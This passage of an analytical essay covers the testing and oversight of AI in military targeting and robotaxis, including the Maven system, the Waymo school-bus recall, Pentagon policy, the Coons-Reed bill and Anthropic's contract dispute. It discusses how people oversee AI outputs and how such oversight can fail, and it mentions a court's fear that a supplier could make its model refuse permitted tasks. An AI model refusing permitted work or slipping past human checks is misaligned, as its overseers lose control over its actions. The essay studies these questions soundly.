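On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on AI in targeting. According to Military Times, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because software may produce targets faster than people can check them.

Military targeting has become faster. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has publicly demonstrated Maven Smart System, which identifies possible targets and passes them to military leaders to consider. He said people previously did this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

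Suppose each group handles 1,000 targets a day and everyone works 12 hours. The larger group has 24 hours of staff time per target, and the smaller one has about 14 minutes. Much of the difference may be clerical work that is no longer needed, but the figures do not show how much of it was time spent checking whether targets were military.

How AI contributed to particular strikes is much less clear. Sources familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that tools including Anthropic's Claude flagged potential targets in the Iran war. In February 2026 a US strike hit an Iranian elementary school. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed, while Common Dreams gives a total of 155 children and staff. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault, but their question is not evidence that it was. Even if software suggested the target, investigators would still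 have to establish whether the error came from the software, old data or the people who approved the strike.

Early reports about Lavender, Israel's targeting software, claimed that operators had only seconds to check each target it suggested. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect and think the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, giving operators more time would not have addressed the main problem, which was that commanders accepted a lower level of confidence than critics wanted.

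Outsiders also struggle to verify that a person made a real decision. A source cited by Transformer doubted that OpenAI's monitoring software could confirm that anyone had reviewed an AI's recommendation before a strike. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still listing what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

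### Whether supervision can replace a test

The best argument for using supervision instead of a test is that people can handle situations no tester anticipated, as when a driver brakes for a man carrying a mattress. The machine's error rate also matters less if the supervisor has time to check its decisions against independent information, such as a second sensor's view of each flagged vehicle.

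The best argument for testing supervision is that the supervisor is part of the system and has a failure rate too. In Tempe and Iraq, organisations relied on people to catch errors without knowing how often they would. Even good supervisors need the machine's test results, because they can't tell when to distrust it if they know nothing about its weaknesses. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which is sensible only if such descriptions are true.

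Supervision is easier to test than the machine in one respect, because testers can stage the machine's errors instead of waiting for them. An army could insert false missile tracks at unexpected moments in long exercises, and a carmaker could make a car on a closed track fail to brake for a dummy after an uneventful hour. By the formula used for weapon trials, if supervisors caught all of 59 independent errors, the result would support a claim that they catch at least 95 per cent. It would hold only for errors like the staged ones, and people who expect a drill may be unusually alert.

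Careful human approval can make up for some of a machine's weaknesses when decisions are slow, as in planning strikes days ahead, but someone still has to check that the approval is careful. If officers approve 99.9 per cent of the targets that software recommends, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. Secretly including some wrong recommendations in an exercise would help to show which is true.

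## What regulators can do about self-driving vehicles

The critics conclude that regulators should act before deployment goes further. Some regulators already examine a company's evidence before its self-driving cars carry passengers. Others let the company decide when its cars are ready and intervene if something goes wrong.

### What companies must show before and after deployment

Under self-certification, American makers need no advance approval, but NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Other regimes ask for more beforehand:

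| Regime | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The maker's own certificate, which covers equipment but not driving | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| European Union | An authority audits the maker, reviews its safety evidence and tests the vehicle | Incident reports, recalls and withdrawal of approval |
| Britain, under its 2024 Act | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | Duties to share data, independent inspectors, fines and suspension |
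| California | Separate permits for tests with a driver, tests without one, and deployment | Regular reports, and suspension of permits |
| China | A ministry approves the vehicle and a city permits the service | Local monitoring, and approval of some software updates |

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let an authority approve up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Each member state still decides where such vehicles may drive, so approval alone doesn't permit a company to run a taxi service. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would lift the limit in stages, and the UN regulation of June 2026 should eventually give manufacturers another route to approval.

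Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. The Act requires safety principles under which vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't quantify that standard. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

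In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles for its self-driving cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The state revised its vehicle rules in April 2026, creating a legal route for driverless freight and changing the requirements on data and emergency plans, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, has sued, alleging that the state didn't properly analyse the costs of automated lorries.

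China's industry ministry and three other agencies launched a national pilot in November 2023 for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. The ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Robotaxi companies negotiate with cities, usually moving from tests with a safety driver to driverless tests and then to paid rides. A failure can keep a company off a city's roads for months, as happened to Baidu, which was absent from Wuhan for four months.

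Advance approval lets an authority refuse a bad vehicle, but the authority's engineers face the same difficulties in testing learned software as the maker's engineers do. An approval is also based on the vehicle as it was on the day of the test.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers autonomous weapons, whether a ministry or a private company makes them. The Act could still apply if a police force used the same software for ordinary policing.

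The EU's AI Act excludes military AI, and it leaves self-driving vehicles mostly to the EU's vehicle type-approval laws. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists those laws, and under Article 2(2) hardly any of the Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in the products they cover. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on training data and human oversight, into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed and simplified other duties. They kept the military exclusion and still left vehicles mainly to type-approval law.

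### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful test of the American recall model because the fault was easy to describe and the company acknowledged it. Every state requires cars in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on an undivided two-lane road, according to Education Week (2026).

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta passed a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and its summary listed one report, from the news media. The story led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own bus cameras. The district's drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the footage showed many violations.

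The school district told NHTSA about 19 incidents in which Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses. In one, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools recorded six more incidents. None of these cars hit anyone, so the federal crash-reporting order would not have revealed the pattern.

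Waymo had designed its software not to hold up buses, and this feature caused the violations. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as being in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road, according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Stopping for school buses and not blocking buses are both sensible rules, and testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem.

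Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), so the recall was a legal record of a repair already made. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but could not require this because Texas law bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles.

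The violations continued, and Austin had counted 20 by 1 December and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. NTSB investigators found that the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Another Waymo passed an Austin bus on 25 March.

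On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had completed the update almost a year earlier. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date.

The recall did not remove the defect, as a recall is supposed to, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. Schools were open for about 13 weeks between the release of the faulty software in August 2025 and the update, and for about 35 weeks between the update and the query. Even if the update had cut the weekly rate by 60 per cent, more than half of the incidents would have come after it.

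NHTSA's statement is also hard to reconcile with the Austin figures, in which 20 of the 24 violations known by mid-January were already known by 1 December. The agency probably knows of incidents that never led to a citation, or that happened later or in other cities. A public list of dates and places would make the record much easier to judge.

### What would have shown that the fix worked

Waymo's faulty software could easily have passed a track test with a borrowed school bus. The company's cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If they met 1,000 stopped school buses a week, the software would have failed at only 0.15 per cent of them and had an 86 per cent chance of completing 100 typical track runs without a mistake.

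Engineers could have learned more by focusing on the known failures. They had video of some 20 incidents and presumably the cars' own recordings. They could have replayed each incident in simulation with the new software, then varied it by adding a longer wait, a bus that creeps forward, or an impatient driver overtaking. The tests also needed to include remote assistants. In January the car stopped and sent the right question to a remote assistant, so a test of the software alone might have counted that encounter as a success.

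Afterwards, regulators could use the bus cameras to check for improvement without relying on Waymo. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, there was only a 5 per cent chance of two school weeks without one, so two such weeks would have been reasonable evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90 per cent would have taken 20 school weeks without a violation. Austin recorded four more violations over roughly four school weeks between 1 December and mid-January. If the fleet hadn't improved at all, there would have been about a 29 per cent chance of four or fewer violations in that time.

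Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). By then the company had declared its repair complete. American recall rules require a maker to describe its remedy, but not to prove beforehand that the remedy works.

The latest evidence is better for Waymo. The company says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If Austin's cameras and police have monitored the cars as closely as before, about 20 school weeks without a citation would amount to the 90 per cent reduction and suggest that the cars now usually stop. That record wouldn't show that the November update caused the improvement, because violations continued for months afterwards.

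Human drivers break this law about 42 million times a year in the United States, according to a survey-based estimate cited by Education Week, and they commit most of the violations that Austin records. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one violation for every 76,000 miles. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would have matched that rate if it drove about 114,000 miles a week in Austin, or 6 per cent of the 2 million miles a week it was then driving in total. The comparison is rough, but before the repair Waymo's cars may have been about as likely as human drivers to break this law. Matching human drivers would not excuse driving past a child, and the comparison makes Waymo's claim to have been better than them by November 2025 look unproven.

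### Exemptions that widen in stages

Some federal standards are written for cars with human drivers. A maker that wants to leave out the brake pedal or the mirrors can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. One legal ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. NHTSA's reviews dealt mainly with equipment, and the agency seldom attached conditions. Any conditions it did attach stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle.

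That method suited automated driving systems badly, because their software and operating areas keep changing. NHTSA announced a new method in June 2025 and described it in a July 2026 notice. The exemption contains one permanent condition, that the vehicles remain under the agency's operational oversight. A separate operational authorization sets what the vehicles may do at first, based on their current abilities. If the company asks to do more, NHTSA can issue a wider authorization without reopening the exemption. It can also tighten the terms if problems appear.

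Amazon's Zoox is the first robotaxi company to receive such an exemption for paid service. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and the exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its cars operate, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. Zoox also needs permits from both California agencies before it can charge for rides there, according to Levin, in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

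The duty to report inappropriate stops is valuable because crash statistics leave them out. The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is less protective, because Zoox had 105 vehicles in July and could grow to nearly 50 times that size within two years. Safety therefore depends largely on what NHTSA requires before it widens an authorization, and its general description of the method doesn't specify a mileage or passing score for the next stage.

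Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, a two-seater that also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, complies with every applicable standard. It began commercial service with the car in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how far the certification relies on Tesla's decision that certain standards don't apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

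A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. One concerns the brake standard, which requires a foot control to operate the brakes. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked its entire answer confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Tesla's engineering chief has said that the limit of 2,500 vehicles would not apply to the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the car does not comply under any reasonable reading of the standards, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. The dispute may go to court.

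Zoox tried self-certification too, in 2022, and NHTSA investigated it. The company later applied for exemptions, first for demonstrations and then for paid rides. It now has a limit on its number of vehicles and extra reporting duties, while Tesla, which didn't apply, has expanded without either. If Tesla's certification stands, other companies will have little reason to apply for exemptions as Zoox did.

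NHTSA gained power over how Zoox's vehicle drives only because the vehicle breaks old equipment rules. Waymo runs a far larger fleet without any operational authorization because its modified ordinary cars have the usual controls. Neither outcome depends on how well the cars drive. NHTSA is now rewriting the equipment rules, and in June 2026 proposed dropping the foot-brake requirement for cars without manual controls. When this work is complete, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Ending exemptions would make sense for brake pedals, but the staged permissions would also end unless Congress or a new driving standard replaced them.

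### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create the missing federal framework by directing NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles, letting manufacturers remove manual controls, and overriding state or local bans on self-driving passenger cars. The Eno Center reports that the bill relies on a safety case led by the manufacturer. Whether it would be stricter than the current system depends on who examines that safety case and how much power states such as California keep.

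The House transportation committee left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill it approved in May, though the bill does cover self-driving lorries. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it would require incident reports, require a human on board automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, and let the federal lorry regulator override some state rules. In the summer, the Eno Center thought this Congress was unlikely to pass a law on self-driving passenger vehicles before it ends in January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse.

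A narrower bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would give NHTSA a year to decide each exemption request. Another, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July, would require the agency to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles behave around emergency crews. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme it had proposed under President Biden. Covington reports that the industry's comments suggested few companies would join, and that safety groups thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

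### The argument that waiting costs lives

Regulators who want to delay self-driving cars have to answer an argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Kalra and Groves. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tested hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over 30 years, releasing the cars early saved more lives in every combination, often over half a million more.

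A simpler calculation shows where such savings come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that self-driving cars start 10 per cent safer than human drivers, improve to 90 per cent safer over ten years, and take over another two per cent of all driving each year. Releasing them now would save about 29,000 more lives in the first decade and 72,000 more in the second than waiting ten years to release the better cars.

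Most of the gain comes in the second decade, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but early release has put more of them on the road. The result therefore depends on how quickly people adopt the cars. If the delayed cars spread twice as fast, perhaps because people trust them more, the gain in the second decade falls to about 32,000. Early release is still better in that case, but a scandal that halted deployment for years could reverse the result. Cruise stopped carrying passengers after one terrible crash, which the company described misleadingly, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

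The argument also assumes that someone knows the cars are 10 per cent safer. At the 2022 death rate, showing a difference that small in deaths would take about 20 billion miles of driving, or nearly a century at Waymo's present pace. Showing it in injuries would take about 70 million miles of city driving, at the rates in Waymo's own comparison. A regulator could therefore check the assumption fairly early for injuries, but would have to take it partly on trust for deaths.

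An average death rate also doesn't show who bears the risk. If robotaxis saved 100 drunk drivers and killed 90 pedestrians who would otherwise have lived, fewer people would die overall, but many people would reasonably object. Cars that share software can also fail together, which a model of average death rates doesn't capture.

The argument for allowing self-driving cars on the road before they are perfect is much stronger for Waymo now than it was in 2017. Its cars' injury record is better than that of human drivers by far more than 10 per cent, and keeping them off the road until then would probably get people hurt. A company whose cars have driven little can't rely on Waymo's record. The argument gives such a company a reason to start on a small scale, where it can collect evidence without exposing many people to risk, and gives regulators a reason to let it expand promptly when the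 evidence is good.

### What each tool would add

Staged permits limit how many people an unproven system can hurt while the company gathers evidence it can't get from tests. Their effectiveness depends on the conditions for moving up a stage, so the regulator should publish those conditions before the company starts. A stage might require a certain number of miles with an injury rate below that of local human drivers, and a drill in which the mobile network fails.

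Independent assessment addresses the maker's bias in choosing evidence. For the school-bus repair, an assessor free to choose the evidence could have asked for the replayed incidents and tests of the remote assistants.

Incident reporting has already helped. NHTSA opened an investigation of the robotaxi company Avride in May 2026 after reviewing crash reports and video, according to Covington. For violations near school buses, though, the agency relied on a television station and a school district with cameras. Companies should have to report these violations, blocked emergency vehicles and long stops in traffic even when there is no crash, along with their mileage in each city. This would probably be the cheapest improvement for the United States, and the data would make staged permits and suspensions work better.

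Regulators could require tests of updates before release, because a repair can fail or break something else. Since 2022, China has required makers to get the industry ministry's approval for updates that affect automated driving, and countries with type approval require makers to check whether an update affects that approval. Reviewing every change would delay urgent repairs, so a regulator might accept a gradual release instead. If Waymo sent an update to 5 per cent of its fleet, those cars would drive about 200,000 miles a week. An update that made them as dangerous as human drivers would cause about three injury crashes in four weeks, with only a 5 per cent chance of none. A gradual release would be much too slow to reveal a rare fault such as the one with school buses, so tests using the replayed incidents would still be important.

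Suspending a service limits harm while the cause is still in dispute. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. NHTSA took almost a year to open its query into Waymo's repair, and Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report could take until early 2028. Stopping a whole service might put passengers back into more dangerous cars, but a regulator can restrict part of it instead. Austin's request covered about eight hours of the school day, and an even narrower order could have kept Waymos off streets where buses were stopping. Since July 2026, California has allowed emergency officials to order a company's cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to comply.

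Making companies liable for harm gives them a reason to look for faults that regulators haven't thought of. Britain already has a scheme in which the insurer first pays the victim of a self-driving car and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to sue over software. But nobody can claim damages when a Waymo illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child. Travis Pickford, of the Austin school district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed. Twenty tickets cost a company with thousands of cars almost nothing, so to have a similar effect, fines would have to rise if violations continue after the company says it has fixed the fault.

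## What governments can do about autonomous weapons

A defence ministry writes the requirements for an autonomous weapon, pays for it, decides whether it is ready, uses it and decides what anyone else may learn about the results. NHTSA regulates robotaxis but doesn't buy them or keep their crashes secret. Outsiders can also find out more about robotaxis. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, a school district with its own cameras could contradict the company, but people in a village attacked by a drone may not even know which army sent it.

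An army has some good reasons to test its weapons, because a drone that misses its target or attacks its own side can get soldiers killed. Generals have less reason to test whether a weapon will attack foreign civilians, who can't vote and can seldom sue. Outside pressure therefore matters most for preventing harm to civilians, and it can come from legislators, suppliers, allies and treaties.

### The Pentagon's argument for speed

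In the Pentagon's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memo on 9 January, Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Rivals are adopting military AI too, and commercial AI is improving very quickly.
2. The side that fields new AI, learns from it and updates it fastest will have the advantage.
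3. Moving too slowly is therefore more dangerous than fielding AI with some faults.
4. So the Pentagon should remove whatever slows it down.

Hegseth put the third step bluntly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.) He ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not in a statute. He also wanted troops to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

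His list of "blockers" to eliminate mentions test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating tests as obstacles. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second meaning.

The argument is strongest in a war like Ukraine's. An opponent who changes his jamming every few weeks can make a drone useless while testers are still checking it, and soldiers may die for lack of a drone that works fairly well. Hegseth also ordered better simulation and wanted feedback from users within days, which should reveal common faults quickly.

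Rare errors take longer to appear, and the memo does little to help find them. The measures it requires cover the speed of deployment, how much people use the AI, its effect on missions and the "objectivity" of its answers, but not the number of attacks on the wrong target. A unit that adopted a recogniser quickly and used it every day could score well even if one strike in 200 hit a civilian vehicle.

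The third step also treats very different systems alike. Moving fast makes sense for an assistant that drafts supply orders, because somebody can usually correct its mistakes, but nobody can undo a strike on a bus. Hegseth also wrote that the United States leads its rivals and has combat data that no other military can replicate. If so, it would risk less by testing for a few more months than a country that is behind.

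### Whether the memo dropped the human-judgment rule

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The memo's text doesn't support this, since it never mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09, and a directive normally stays in force until someone cancels or replaces it. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the requirement as Pentagon policy.

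Human Rights Watch has better grounds for worrying about what could happen next. The memo orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The human-judgment rule comes from the Pentagon, not Congress, so the Barrier Removal Board might have the formal authority to waive it. The memo also has a classified annex. There is no public evidence that the board has waived the rule, and President Trump's June order to update the directive gives the Pentagon a more direct way to change the rule.

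The rule was also deliberately vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Commanders could therefore accept much less human involvement without any change to the rule.

### The duty to test first

Regan and Davidovic answered this kind of argument in 2023, in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*. They extend just war theory, the ethics of when and how states may fight, to what states owe other people while preparing to fight. They accept that a state may develop AI weapons to protect its population. But they argue that it must rigorously test each weapon and review its legality before deploying it, and must avoid developing weapons in ways that frighten rivals into skipping their own tests.

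Hegseth treats the race as a fact the United States must respond to. Regan and Davidovic think a government's own words and actions partly determine how fast its rivals go, and they advise against talking about an "AI arms race" or a decisive advantage. Hegseth's memo uses the phrase "AI arms race" and repeatedly calls for "Military AI Dominance", which gives a Chinese planner who reads it some reason to hurry.

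They would accept some risk of failure, provided the failure does no harm, and they recommend fielding weapons gradually. An army could first use a new drone only to find vehicles, then let it attack radars in empty areas, and allow attacks near villages only after more tests. Soldiers would get a useful drone early, which answers much of Hegseth's complaint about delay. Testers would also have to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a person doing the same job.

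Their position has two weaknesses. They don't specify how much testing counts as rigorous, so the Pentagon could claim that it already complies. Restraint also reassures rivals only if they can see it, so an extra year of testing may not reassure them.

An army owes care to the civilians near its targets, so it should test its weapons even if its enemy doesn't and even if testing fails to reassure rivals. If delay threatens a country's survival, as it may for Ukraine, shorter tests could be justifiable for weapons that stay near the front line. This argument is much weaker for a country whose survival isn't in question, so on present evidence Regan and Davidovic have a stronger case than the Pentagon.

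### What Congress could require

On 8 June 2026, two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026). Two days later, the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy act with largely similar language, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Both texts call for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping people responsible, and neither opposes autonomous weapons.

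The bill turns much of Directive 3000.09 into law, but it changes who does the checking:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies before development | Three senior officials | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Who verifies before fielding | Three senior officials | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Role of the independent test director | Approves test plans for major and designated programmes | Must ensure that every covered system works under realistic conditions |
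| When a weapon needs a new review | After a substantial change | After three years |
| Ways to avoid the reviews | Exempt categories, and waivers for urgent military need | A longer list of exempt categories |

One under secretary would replace a panel of three officials. That under secretary also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so the same person would have to both hurry weapons along and decide whether they are ready. The bill doesn't repeal the directive, so the older reviews could continue alongside the new ones unless the Pentagon drops them when it rewrites the directive.

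The bill's great advantage is that it would be a statute, which the Barrier Removal Board can't waive and a defence secretary can't cancel with a memo. It would also make the independent test director responsible for cheap drones that the director does not currently oversee.

The test director's office may not have enough staff for this. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and Hegseth's 2025 order left it with 46 posts. If the law covered even 100 of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, each staff member would have about two AI systems to judge, on top of the ships, aircraft and missiles the office already has to judge.

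### Gaps in the bill

The directive and the bill both exempt supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks from the reviews, but the bill also exempts them from its testing rules. If the Pentagon later weakened the directive's testing rules, the new law would not require testing for these weapons.

A more unusual exemption covers weapons that nobody monitors continuously. To use it, the defence secretary would have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. This comparison is sensible and resembles the one between robotaxis and human drivers. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. But the secretary would supply the evidence, and the committees would have only that time to notice any gaps in it.

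The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", without much success. It creates one level for weapons that would pose little or no risk to life if they failed, and another for those that would pose a moderate or high risk. These levels describe how dangerous a weapon is, and the bill doesn't specify what a person must know or decide at either one.

The committee's more concrete version would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which investigators could use to trace the cause of a wrongful strike. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as NHTSA collects crash reports.

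Neither the directive nor the bill settles a case that Just Security describes. An operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones start searching for them one by one. The Pentagon could call the swarm semi-autonomous, and therefore skip the senior reviews, because a person selected the formation, even though the drones themselves determine which tanks belonged to it.

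It is uncertain how much of this will become law. On 5 June, the House committee approved a shorter version that would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. As of October, Congress had still not finished the act.

Meanwhile, the leaders of Project Agincourt have set near-term deadlines for the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

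Congress has some leverage over the command. The National Law Review explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants for it may also require legislation. Senators could ask for stronger testing rules in return.

### When a supplier refuses

A company can restrict how armed forces use its AI by selling it only with conditions. Hegseth's January memo was partly an attempt to end such conditions. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services.

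Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. On 27 February, Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch.

OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, which is a technical obstacle to using them in autonomous weapons but not necessarily a legal one. American law has no general ban on fully autonomous weapons, so a contract that permits any lawful use of the models would allow their use in these weapons unless another clause ruled it out.

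Anthropic sued, and the courts have ruled differently under two separate legal provisions. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including further review.

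Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant to the legal definition.

The fear is partly reasonable, because a commander can't depend on software that its supplier might restrict during an operation. A limit that both sides accept in advance doesn't create that problem. It could also give the customer useful safety information, since the supplier often knows better where a model is unreliable.

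A supplier's refusal, however, is a weak way to control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon quickly found another company, and other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. A drone that recognises lorries with a small vision model doesn't need Claude. Many people who share Anthropic's worries would also prefer that elected legislators, rather than a company, set the limits. The dispute may matter more for its effect on Congress. Liang links the June bills to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy.

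### Testing together

Governments could also agree on how to test autonomous weapons. REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, met in Spain in 2026. The commitment from that summit recommended risk assessments and robust testing before armed forces adopt AI, according to Tsagas's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. An expert commission that advised REAIM had proposed a permanent dialogue between states, a network of specialists to spread knowledge, and human responsibility from a system's design through its use. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* compares calling for such measures now to "screaming into the void", given the direction of American policy.

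If governments agree only on "robust testing", each army decides how much and what kind of testing to do, as it did under the earlier US-sponsored declaration. Cummings proposes physical test ranges and specific protocols, which would give governments something more definite to share. Suppose five allies buy the same drone, and each runs 60 trials without a failure. Each could claim a reliability of at least 95 per cent from its own trials. If they all used the same software version and protocol, they could combine their 300 trials and claim at least 99 per cent. Without a common protocol, they might not be able to combine the results.

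Armies worry that sharing test results would help their enemies. An opponent who learns that a recogniser fails in snow knows when to attack. Allies can share such results secretly, as they already share other military information, and publish only the test procedure. Regan and Davidovic point out that the United States already treats its legal reviews of weapons this way, disclosing the process but not the review of any particular weapon.

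Sharing safety methods with a rival is harder to justify, because the methods might also make its weapons more effective. But a country may be in more danger from a neighbour's unreliable weapons than from slightly better ones, particularly if their armies face each other across a tense border. The country could share ways to shut a weapon down safely without revealing anything about how to find targets.

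### The two-part treaty proposal

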